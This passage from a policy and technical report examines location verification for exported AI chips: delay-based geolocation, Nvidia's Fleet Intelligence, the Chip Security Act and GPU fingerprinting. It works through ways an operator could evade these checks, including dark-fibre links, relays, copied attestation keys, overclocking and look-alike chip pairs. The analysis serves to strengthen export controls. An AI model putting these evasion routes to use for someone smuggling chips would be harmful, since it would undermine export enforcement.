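Signing time causes the same problem for GPUs as for TPMs, though a smaller one if GPUs sign faster. A GPU that took 20 ms to sign would seem to be up to 2,000 km from a landmark in the same building, and the Singapore landmark could no longer rule out Hainan. If the verifier subtracted the 20 ms, O could make the chip seem closer than it is by making it sign faster. O should have less time to save if the chip replies with a hash instead of a signature. Kohls and Diaz note that a constant computing time is easy to account for, but variation between machines reduces accuracy.

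The host machine also adds delay, and repeating the measurement removes only part of it. If the verifier bases its allowance for this delay on typical servers, O can tune its own server to be faster and use the time saved to cover extra distance. The design note favours newer products that place the processor and GPU together, which limits how far apart O can move them.

Calibration can create a much larger gap. According to Kohls and Diaz, signals cross the internet at 0.22 to 0.67 times the speed of light. The upper figure is the speed in fibre, so a disc based on it is often far larger than it needs to be. To shrink the discs, landmarks can time messages to one another and use the known distances between them to work out how far a signal normally travels in a given time. The design note recommends a curve that lies above about 95 percent of these measurements. With smaller discs, more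 honest owners can show that their chips are outside restricted countries. But the curve describes ordinary internet traffic, and O may have a faster connection.

Suppose signals around Singapore normally travel at 0.4 times the speed of light, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 60 km of distance. A reply that takes 28 ms would then seem to come from within 1,680 km, and the verifier would rule out Shenzhen. But a nearly straight private fibre from Shenzhen could deliver a reply in that time.

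Network companies lease out unused fibres of this kind, known as dark fibre, and Brass and Aarne put the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A link between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At the same rates, 2,600 km would cost about $160,000 to $2.4 million a month. O could spread this cost over many chips, since one fibre can carry the replies of an entire data centre. For comparison, AI Frontiers mentions a single smuggling operation that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia.

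Brass and Aarne found that researchers working on locating devices generally assume, often without saying so, that nobody uses dark fibre. Verifiers can avoid this assumption by calculating each disc's radius from the full speed of light in fibre, which a private cable can approach but not exceed. To send signals faster, O would need a radio or laser link through air or space, and converting the signal between the link and the fibre at each end takes time.

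The distance between landmarks also matters. If the nearest landmark to a chip in Hanoi were in Singapore, about 2,200 km away, a round trip over even a perfect connection would take 22 ms, and the disc would reach into China whatever the owner did. Brass and Aarne suggest a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, which are far from restricted countries. In parts of Asia and eastern Europe, each landmark might cover only one large city and its surroundings. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide.

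Borders leave the least room for error. The table gives the shortest possible round trip between pairs of cities, mostly examples from Brass and Aarne:

| Cities | Approximate distance | Through fibre | At the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

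To show that a chip is in Gdansk and not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk must receive a reply in less than a millisecond. If signing added a millisecond, even a chip in Gdansk would reply too late. Subtracting an allowance for signing time that is one millisecond too large would let a chip in Kaliningrad pass.

Brass and Aarne propose placing several landmarks in and around such cities, but landmarks close to a hostile country are easier for its agents to reach. An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report a time that is too short, while delaying network traffic can only make the measured time longer. Brass and Aarne cite a study by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

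### Measured accuracy

The best evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary servers. Kohls and Diaz tested VerLoc on Nym, an anonymous communication network with thousands of servers. VerLoc has no trusted landmarks, so the servers measure the delays between one another. Each server pinged every other server 200 times and published the shortest times. Kohls and Diaz used these times to calculate the best-fitting position for each of 943 servers in Europe.

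The median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because some estimates were very far off. Using 80 reference servers instead of 40 changed the median by less than half a kilometre. The true positions were also uncertain, because Kohls and Diaz relied on the town each server's owner had reported, which may sometimes have been wrong.

They also gave each server a confidence score, the share of its measurements that implied a plausible signal speed. About two thirds of the servers scored above the chosen threshold. Their median error was 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest. An export authority that acted only on high-confidence results would get more accurate estimates but have no usable estimate for about a third of the servers.

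Landmarks need to be in several directions from the device. In simulations of a European network, VerLoc identified the correct country 92 percent of the time. Servers in Spain, at the south-western edge of the continent, were harder to locate than servers in Romania. When VerLoc placed a Spanish server in the wrong country, the landmarks were on one side of it 95 percent of the time, compared with only about 20 percent for misplaced Romanian servers.

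Other simulations included dishonest servers that claimed to be in another country, delayed their replies and reported false times. In a network of 1,000 servers, when up to a quarter of them lied, VerLoc accepted no false locations but wrongly rejected 58 honest servers. When 30 percent lied, it accepted three false locations and wrongly rejected 105 honest servers. A scheme with trusted landmarks would avoid the false reports, though chip owners could still delay their replies.

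The VerLoc figures describe errors in a best estimate. For a chip whose owner may be lying, a more useful figure is the greatest distance the chip could be from its declared location. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024), in *BFT-PoLoc*, calculate this for servers that take part in blockchain networks. Suppose a landmark is at distance *D* from the declared location and its disc has radius *r*. In a direction at angle φ from the line pointing straight away from the landmark, the device could be at most

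*R*(φ) = √(*r*² − *D*² sin² φ) − *D* cos φ

from its declared location. If *D* is 300 km and *r* is 400 km, the device could be 100 km farther from the landmark than declared (φ = 0°), or up to 700 km away in the direction of the landmark and beyond it (φ = 180°). A second landmark on the opposite side would greatly reduce the second figure.

If every landmark were honest, the smallest *R* in each direction would be the true limit. Sheng and colleagues assume that some landmarks may report times that are too short, so in each direction they discard as many of the smallest values as there could be dishonest landmarks, then use the smallest one left. The uncertainty in the device's location is the largest of these limits across all directions.

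With 450 landmarks, the uncertainty was less than 100 km for about 45 percent of honest devices and less than 1,000 km for about 95 percent. The design note overstates these results when it cites them as evidence of accuracy within 100 km. About one in twenty honest devices could have been over 1,000 km from where they claimed to be. The method also calibrates its discs with delays between the landmarks, so a device on an unusually fast private link could be even farther away.

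Internet traffic may take different routes in each direction, so half the round-trip time is not always a good estimate of the one-way delay. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015) developed Client Presence Verification, which accounts for these differences and checks whether a device is inside a triangle formed by three verifiers. This suits a claim such as "the chip is in this region", but the verifiers have to surround the region. The design note prefers Sheng and colleagues' method because it allows more freedom in where to put landmarks.

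Tests on AI chips are less advanced. Avellar and Grunewald describe a successful but rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, and Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Neither gives an accuracy figure. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located two rented GPUs to within 270 km and 44 km, but it identified the chips by their physical behaviour instead of a signing key. Published results do not yet show how much delay signing and the host machine add across a large fleet of GPUs, or how often honest owners would fail a strict time limit.

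### Cost and the choice of adversary

Brass and Aarne estimated that a system to keep chips out of restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimated that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so running 50 landmarks would cost at most $325,000 a year. Existing chips have security hardware that could probably hold the key and answer challenges after a firmware update.

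Later estimates are higher. Transformer quotes an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald use this range and add less than $1 million for firmware. Renting cloud servers could reduce the cost, but the design note warns that some cloud companies route traffic through their own private networks, which can add delay. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the value of the chips. Nvidia is already developing a tool based on the same principle.

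Whether the system is worth having depends on who is trying to deceive it. Brass and Aarne distinguish three kinds of adversary:

- Minimally adversarial companies spend little on cheating and are anxious not to get caught. American technology companies are their example.
- Covertly adversarial companies will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery, like an international shell company that buys chips for someone else.
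- Openly adversarial actors, such as a hostile state, have large resources and do not mind if others find out.

For companies in the first group, even GPS might be enough. Brass and Aarne expect timing to deter most of the second group too, because a smuggler would have to keep every chip's replies consistent at all times. A registry of declared locations would make that harder. If O's chips are registered in Canada, O cannot use them in South Africa and make them appear to be in Canada just by delaying all their replies, since the resulting discs would cover much of the world. O would need chips registered near the place where it wants to use them.

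They do not claim that timing can reliably locate the chips of a determined state, but it would force such a state to build and maintain a system for faking replies, and a mistake could expose it. They compare the method to a spam filter, which is worth using even though skilled senders get past it. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend timing as a continuous first check that can trigger a video or on-site inspection.

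That is a sensible standard for export controls, where catching some smugglers and raising costs for the rest is an improvement. An agreement between governments needs a stricter one. The verifier would want landmarks close to each declared data centre, often inside the inspected country, where the government could tamper with them or with the network around them. Landmarks across the border would be safer, but their discs would be larger and so include more places other than the declared site where the chips might be.

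## Nvidia's location tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that it says can verify where its chips are. The software began as a monitoring service for data centres, and in November 2026 Nvidia started presenting it as a tool for enforcing export controls. Congress is close to requiring some kind of diversion check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A delay measurement may locate some other machine unless the chip's own key signs each timed reply, but neither Nvidia's guides nor the bill requires that signature.

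### How a GPU reports to Nvidia

Nvidia (2026) made the service generally available in May, free for companies that own, operate or rent its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the machine hosting the GPUs. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, and the customer sees them on a dashboard.

The agent also arranges attestations:

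1. The customer creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website. The agent exchanges it for a login credential and the addresses of several Nvidia servers, one of them for nonces, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide.
2. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements, and the GPU signs them with a key that leads back to Nvidia's root certificate.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

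The nonce server suggests that Nvidia chooses the nonces itself, which would prevent replays.

Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can use the rest of the service, but Nvidia then has to rely on agent reports that the GPU hasn't signed. An operator who controls the host could alter the agent to report a chip that is no longer there. This is a serious gap for export controls because smugglers trade Hopper chips. Transformer cites a report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen.

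### Declared and measured location

In Nvidia's guides, the customer supplies a machine's location. Each machine can belong to a "compute zone", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* defines as a group of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, a state or a country. That guide covers an older version of the service, in which customers assigned zones on the dashboard. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide describes the newer version, in which the customer enters the zone when enrolling the agent. The dashboard shows "Unassigned" if the customer leaves the zone out, and the customer can overwrite it later. Operator O could therefore enrol a GPU in Shenzhen and enter "Singapore". The GPU's attestation would still pass because it has no entry for location.

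The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* summarises a Reuters report that Nvidia's software times communication with the company's servers and infers a chip's location about as accurately as other internet-based methods. Nvidia was less specific at first. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* spoke of monitoring "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", and the company had not formally confirmed that the software could physically locate a chip.

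By November 2026 Nvidia was saying that the tool verifies location, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company did not explain how this would work in audits. Nvidia describes no delay measurement and gives no landmark positions, time limits or error rates in its May announcement, its guides to using and configuring the agent, or its *Architecture* guide, which traces the agent's data from collection to export.

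If the Reuters account is right, Nvidia runs the landmarks, so O cannot easily tamper with them. But Nvidia sells chips to the operators it is checking and may lose business if they fail the location check. An export authority would have more reason to trust the results if someone else ran the landmarks or could audit the landmarks' records.

The more important unknown is which key signs the timed replies. The GPU's attestation key signs the firmware measurements, but Nvidia does not say in these documents that it also signs the timed replies. If the agent produces those replies without the GPU, Nvidia measures the distance to the host, and the GPU could be somewhere else.

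Internet addresses would be even weaker evidence of location. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the operator can send the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that many companies use for ordinary security reasons. A verifier that looked up the sender's internet address would find the proxy, which could be in any country O chose.

### Settings that suit an owner

By default, the agent requests an attestation every 24 hours. The operator can change the interval, to as little as five minutes, or switch attestation off. A daily check is frequent enough to deter most smuggling, because O cannot fly a rack of servers back from China every day. The bigger problems are the option to switch attestation off and the `unenroll` command, which deletes the agent's credentials and ends its reports to Nvidia.

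These settings suit the service's original purpose. An owner who monitors its own machines needs to be able to retire one, and has no reason to enter a false location. But when the owner is being inspected, the verifier needs a rule for machines that stop reporting. Nvidia gives no such rule in its May announcement or its guides to the agent. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia also cannot use the software to switch off a missing chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Somebody would have to contact the owner or visit the site.

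Nvidia does not discuss relays or copied keys in these documents either. The firmware check alone would not expose a GPU in Shenzhen that O had enrolled under "Singapore" and connected through a server in Singapore. A delay measurement could expose it, but only if the GPU had to sign within the time limit and O had not copied its key.

Fleet Intelligence can still make smuggling harder for less careful operators. Nvidia has reason to investigate a GPU that reports from a Chinese internet address or stops reporting soon after delivery. Attestation also makes it harder to pass off one compliant GPU as a hundred missing ones, if Nvidia compares the device identifiers with its sales records.

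### From voluntary use to a condition of sale

Jacobs doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it. Nvidia began to limit that choice in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. At the time, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

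On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* says the tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

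The figure of 100,000 GPUs shows that companies can run the software at scale, but it doesn't measure how well the software detects smuggling. Most of those companies presumably installed it by choice and had little to hide. A shell company that buys servers from a distributor and ships them to China may never have dealt with Nvidia directly, so a rule for neoclouds might not cover it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

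The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text is clear on the main points.

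If the Act becomes law, the Commerce Secretary would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow someone to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. This duty would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using only techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the Act becomes law.

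The committee's text of the bill allows a mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. This is broader than the description in a Reuters explainer in The Standard, which says the bill requires chipmakers to track the location of their processors. Rehman counts about four options, including location checks by ping, and says one is enough and the Commerce Department decides which. The department could therefore carry out the Act entirely through site visits, without requiring any chip to answer a challenge. It could also accept Fleet Intelligence. How much the Act protects against relays would then depend on how strictly the department interprets "reliable verification".

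Unlike Nvidia's guides, the committee's version has a rule for chips that stop responding. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, the Commerce Department must require a report, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The report must cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to "spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. Relaying a challenge seems to qualify. But a successful relay gives the verifier a valid answer and no evidence of tampering, so the rule would mainly catch failed relays.

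The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, but stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. The original bill set shorter deadlines of 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment. It also obliged the department to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, which the committee's version only permits.

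The committee's version also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the department should be required to do this, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. The records would also give the department a chip registry, which it would need to notice chips that never report.

### The defence bill

The Act's sponsors have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. In early November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, according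 to unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They also said that the text had changed very little in the negotiations.

The Act was not yet law, because Congress still had to release the final text of the defence bill and vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, so the Act's chances are good. But a year earlier, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from that year's bill.

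The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more control over chip exports. It also includes the Match Act, which would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sales of chipmaking machines to China.

Location checks cannot detect when Chinese companies rent chips in overseas data centres. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate these rentals. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, and the department issued its own rule on the subject in November 2026.

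### Objections from industry and China

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to the scale of smuggling and the weakness of existing enforcement. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff and little money to follow chips through a chain of distributors in several countries. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

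That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first, and warned that the law could cost too much without achieving its aims. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other members of an industry group later called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

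The complaint that it is untested has some merit. Published trials on AI chips are small, and neither Nvidia's announcement nor its guides include results showing how often Fleet Intelligence gives a wrong location. It is harder to argue that the bill is infeasible, because the committee's version accepts site audits and requires only feasible techniques. Nvidia has also weakened that argument by making its own tool compulsory for some customers. Newsroom America summarises a report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically possible. That is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but Nvidia's later announcement is consistent with it.

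In 2025 Chinese authorities raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips, apparently in part because of the bill, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or "kill switches". Measuring delay requires neither, because the chip only has to sign a nonce, which reveals nothing to the landmark about the data the chip is processing. Nvidia also says that its agent can only read information from the host, and it has published the code so that customers can check.

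Fleet Intelligence, however, collects far more data than a location check needs. By default, the agent sends data to Nvidia every minute, including how heavily each GPU is working and how much power it draws. Operators can exclude some of this data in the agent's settings. A foreign government might reasonably object to an American company having such data about its data centres, even if the company could not switch anything off. A separate program that only answered signed, timed challenges would remove most of this concern and give the verifier better evidence of where the chip is.

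## Copied keys and hardware fingerprints

A signed reply to a timed challenge shows where a chip is only if the attestation key exists only on that chip. Once operator O has copied the key, any computer with the copy can sign the reply, and the landmark measures the distance to that computer instead of the chip.

Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have extracted their attestation keys, using equipment that *Proof of Cloud* says cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD place such attacks outside their threat models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that location checks need a key that survives physical attack, and that it is unclear whether current AI chips have one.

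### What a copied key makes possible

For a relay, O has to keep a genuine chip switched on, connected and running approved software. With a copied key, O needs only a small computer that signs each nonce. That computer can sign any measurements O likes, so the attestation is no longer evidence of what software is running either.

Suppose O has registered a chip in Singapore, copied its key and moved the chip to Shenzhen. A cheap server in the Singapore data centre can use the copied key to answer every landmark with the same delay as the chip would have.

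O does not need a machine at the declared site. If the site is halfway between landmarks in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, 150 km from each, O can put one copy of the key beside each landmark. Each copy waits 1.5 ms before replying, the time a signal would need to travel to the site and back through fibre, so the two discs meet at the declared site. If the copies replied at once, the discs would not overlap, and the verifier could tell that the key was in two places. The copies don't have to communicate, because each signs only its own landmark's nonce. O would need another copy for each additional landmark, which is consistent with the proof by Chandran and colleagues that timing cannot confirm a position when colluding devices share the same credentials.

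A chip registry limits the damage because each endorsement certificate belongs to one chip, so O has to extract a separate key for every chip it wants to move. The equipment may be cheap, but opening thousands of servers is slow. Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location checks as highly effective for export controls, although these checks depend on the chip's own attestation. That rating seems fair for smugglers who want to resell chips quickly. But a government hiding a cluster from a treaty partner could supply the labour, and the manufacturer would not know which certificates to revoke, because a copied key produces the same signatures as the original.

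### Identifying a chip by its behaviour

The proposed answer is to recognise the chip by something that nobody can copy out of it. No two chips of the same model are physically identical, because manufacturing leaves small differences in their transistors and wires. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into an identity. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) defines a PUF as a physical system *P* that reacts to a challenge *c*, a string of bits, with a response

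*r* = *P*(*c*)

The response depends on both the challenge and the manufacturing variations, which existing technology cannot reproduce. A verifier uses a PUF in two phases, enrolment and checking:

1. Before the chip is sold, the verifier sends it many random challenges and records each pair (*c*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).
2. Later, a landmark picks a challenge from the list that it has never used, sends it and starts its clock.
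3. The chip runs the function and returns a new response, *r*′.
4. The landmark accepts if *r*′ is close enough to the recorded *r*ᵢ and arrived in time.

"Close enough" is necessary because physical measurements are noisy, and a genuine chip rarely gives exactly the same response twice.

Each check needs a new challenge, just as each attestation needs a new nonce, because O could otherwise replay a stored response. The challenges must also be unpredictable and numerous, or O could collect the responses in advance. The recorded challenge-response pairs must be kept secret, because anyone who stole the list could answer without the chip.

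Some PUFs have only one response and so cannot work this way. The best-known kind uses SRAM, a fast type of memory found in most processors. When an SRAM cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny mismatches between its transistors usually decide which. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, explain that this start-up pattern is most often used to generate a secret key, and that Microsemi and NXP have sold products with the technology. This way, the chip doesn't have to store the key permanently, but an attacker who reads the key while the chip is using it can still copy it. The verifier then couldn't tell the original chip from another device that has the key.

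### Threads racing for a counter

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes a fingerprint that accepts challenges and runs as ordinary software on existing GPUs. It builds on work by Hohentanner and colleagues, who let many threads (parallel strands of a program) compete to read and increase a shared counter. The number each thread reads shows its place in the order. This order differs between GPUs, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

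Tee and Happel made the race depend on a challenge, which they call a seed. A GPU has many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, 132 of them in Nvidia's H200. In each round, the seed determines which thread from each multiprocessor joins the race and how long it waits before trying the counter. The program warms the GPU up, runs many rounds and combines all the counter values into one long list.

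They tested 24 H200s, rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the absolute differences between corresponding values:

*D*(*r*, *r*′) = Σⱼ |*r*ⱼ − *r*′ⱼ|

They then assigned each check to the GPU with the closest recorded fingerprint. This identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Occasionally a GPU produced a fingerprint unlike its others, so they also tried running each check twice and using the run that matched better. That raised the accuracy to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 percent). In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints, so a stored answer to one seed would not pass as the answer to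 another.

This is a good result for a method that needs no new hardware or machine learning, but the task was easier than a real check. The program only had to choose the best match from 24 GPUs that always included the right one. A landmark has to decide whether a response is close enough to one particular record when the real chip may be absent.

Enrolment also takes time, because every future check uses up a seed. One check a day for five years requires about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, enrolling each GPU before sale would take almost 12 hours. Enrolment for hourly checks would take 24 times as long, or nearly 12 days.

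### How much distance three seconds can hide

A landmark must time the fingerprint as well as compare it, and 2.9 seconds is very long by the standards of a location check. As with signing time, O can turn any time it saves on the expected figure into distance. For a running time of *T* milliseconds and a saving of a fraction *ε*, the extra distance through fibre is

Δ*d* = 100 km × *ε* × *T*

A saving of 1 percent is 29 ms, enough time for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. O could therefore keep the chip in Shenzhen, forward each seed to it from Singapore, and hide the 26 ms round trip by making the chip run 0.9 percent faster. O would not have to extract a key or imitate the fingerprint, since the real chip would produce it.

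Tee and Happel recognise the problem and name overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to gain time. They don't report how much the running time varied between runs, but other measurements suggest that the variation could matter. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports over 18,800 hours of data from GPUs at five large computing centres. The study was motivated by evidence that manufacturing differences and power management make processors of the same model perform differently. The verifier could record each chip's speed at enrolment, but power management can still change that speed later. To limit the hidden distance to 100 km, the verifier would have to predict the length of a 2.9-second run to within one millisecond, or about 0.03 percent.

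A shorter program would help, because saving 1 percent of a 10 ms run would hide only 10 km of distance. But the fingerprint combines many rounds to overcome noise, so cutting the run to 1/300 of its length would remove most of the information that distinguishes one GPU from another.

A copied key can still mislead the verifier if the landmark checks a fast signature and a slow fingerprint separately. Suppose it times the signature to find the location and requests the fingerprint to confirm the chip's identity. A copy of the key in Singapore can answer the timed request while the real chip in Shenzhen supplies the fingerprint, and both answers will be correct. The verifier learns that O still has access to the chip and, from the fingerprint's arrival time, that the chip is probably within a few thousand kilometres of the landmark.

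### Latency maps of rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay's *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 preprint, combines a fingerprint with a location check in a different way. Its method is meant for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether it is the model they paid for and is located where the provider promised. Many rented GPUs do not offer attestation to the customer, so the method uses only a program that any customer can run.

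The program measures how many clock cycles each streaming multiprocessor takes to read from different parts of memory. Some multiprocessors are farther from a given part of memory than others, so the results form a map of delays. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented Nvidia GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. On the RTX 5090, the map hardly changed during six hours at full load. A multiprocessor's readings typically varied by 0.09 cycles, about 0.025 percent of the average reading.

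The map clearly shows a GPU's general design. The B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and a read that crosses between them takes 30 cycles longer. The V100 shows no such division. A provider would therefore have trouble passing off an older model as a newer one.

The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. In their preprint, Alpay and Alpay report 100 percent accuracy in telling an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. They acknowledge that this does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model, and they cite earlier research on that point.

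To locate the machine hosting the B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, called probes, at published positions. They had probes time a connection to the machine, and 169 got a reply. They discarded one because its time was physically impossible for its listed position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations included as a test. The closest probe had a round trip of 0.79 ms, so the machine was at most 79 km from it.

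Alpay and Alpay claim that the fingerprint "closes that gap" left by relays, because a proxy in another place could not reproduce the enrolled GPU's map. The experiment does not support this. The probes timed replies from an open network port on the host, which did not involve the GPU. The program measured the map separately, without a time limit. O could put a host at the declared site, let it answer the probes and pass the customer's program to a GPU elsewhere. The final certificate contains cryptographic hashes of both sets of results. These would reveal later changes to either set, but they do not show that both came from the same place.

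The map also does not depend on a fresh challenge, because it is meant to stay the same. For the RTX 5090, it consists of 5,440 values, from 170 multiprocessors measured at 32 points each. O could record these values once and return them, with a little random noise, whenever someone asked. Requesting a random subset would not help, because O would already have all of them.

Alpay and Alpay are more cautious elsewhere, where they describe the guarantees as weaker than those of vendor attestation and say that the certificate works for cooperative hosts. The method is cheap and useful for a customer who suspects a careless or mildly dishonest provider, but it does not help much against an operator who is prepared to build a relay.

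### Years, temperatures and large fleets

A fingerprint that a verifier records at the factory must still match after the chip has been shipped overseas and has run hot for years. The longest tests have been on SRAM. Wang and colleagues, who worked for the PUF company Intrinsic-ID, switched 16 small circuit boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. On average, a board's memory pattern differed from its own reference in 2.49 percent of bits at the start and 2.97 percent after two years. Patterns from different boards differed in about 47 percent of bits, so the boards were still easy to tell apart after ageing.

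Those boards stayed at room temperature, but *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) tested SRAM from three microcontrollers at nine temperatures between −5 and 85 °C and aged the boards in an oven at 80 °C. The tests were meant to identify second-hand chips by the effects of ageing, which shows that ageing can leave a measurable trace even where it does not hide the chip's identity.

GPU fingerprints need similar tests, because the delays and races they rely on may not age in the same way. Tee and Happel leave open how transport, power cycles and temperature affect the fingerprints. They suggest recording each chip under a range of conditions or correcting for changes afterwards. The verifier cannot just accept a looser match, because that makes imitation easier. O also controls the cooling and could blame a failed check on heat.

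SRAM may not be usable as a physical unclonable function (PUF) on modern GPUs. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) found enough uninitialised memory for a PUF on Nvidia's GTX 295, an old graphics card, but none on a newer generation. A manufacturer could build a PUF into a future chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions PUFs as a possible way to identify AI chips but says their security and feasibility need more research.

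The best field data on ordinary GPUs come from *DrawnApart*, a paper by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues on tracking people online. Their method times small drawing tasks in a web browser to compare the speeds of a GPU's processing units. In the laboratory, it distinguished ten identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards with 95.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the same cards fell to 70 percent with a different timing method.

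Laor and colleagues then collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In the test closest to real use, the program had one to ten earlier collections from each device and correctly matched a single new measurement to its device in 5 to 9 percent of cases. That is over a hundred times better than guessing but useless as proof of identity. The fingerprints drifted only slowly over 130 days, and browser updates had a limited effect. A verifier of AI chips would have better conditions than a website, with direct access to the GPU and more time for measurements. But accuracy fell so much between the laboratory and the field that results from 24 rented H200s may not hold in wider use.

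Both kinds of error are more serious when there are many chips. Tee and Happel's confidence interval for paired runs still allows an error rate of 1.5 percent. If genuine chips failed at that rate, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 false alarms a day.

False matches are harder to measure. The 24 GPUs form 276 possible pairs, too few to reveal rare resemblances. An operator with 10,000 GPUs has about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million were similar enough to be mistaken for each other, the operator would have about 50 such pairs and could look for them by running the same seeds on all its chips. It could then move one chip from each pair elsewhere and use the other to pass the verifier's checks for both. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence from far more chips than anyone has tested, or fingerprints long enough to make such resemblances extremely unlikely.

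### Modelling attacks

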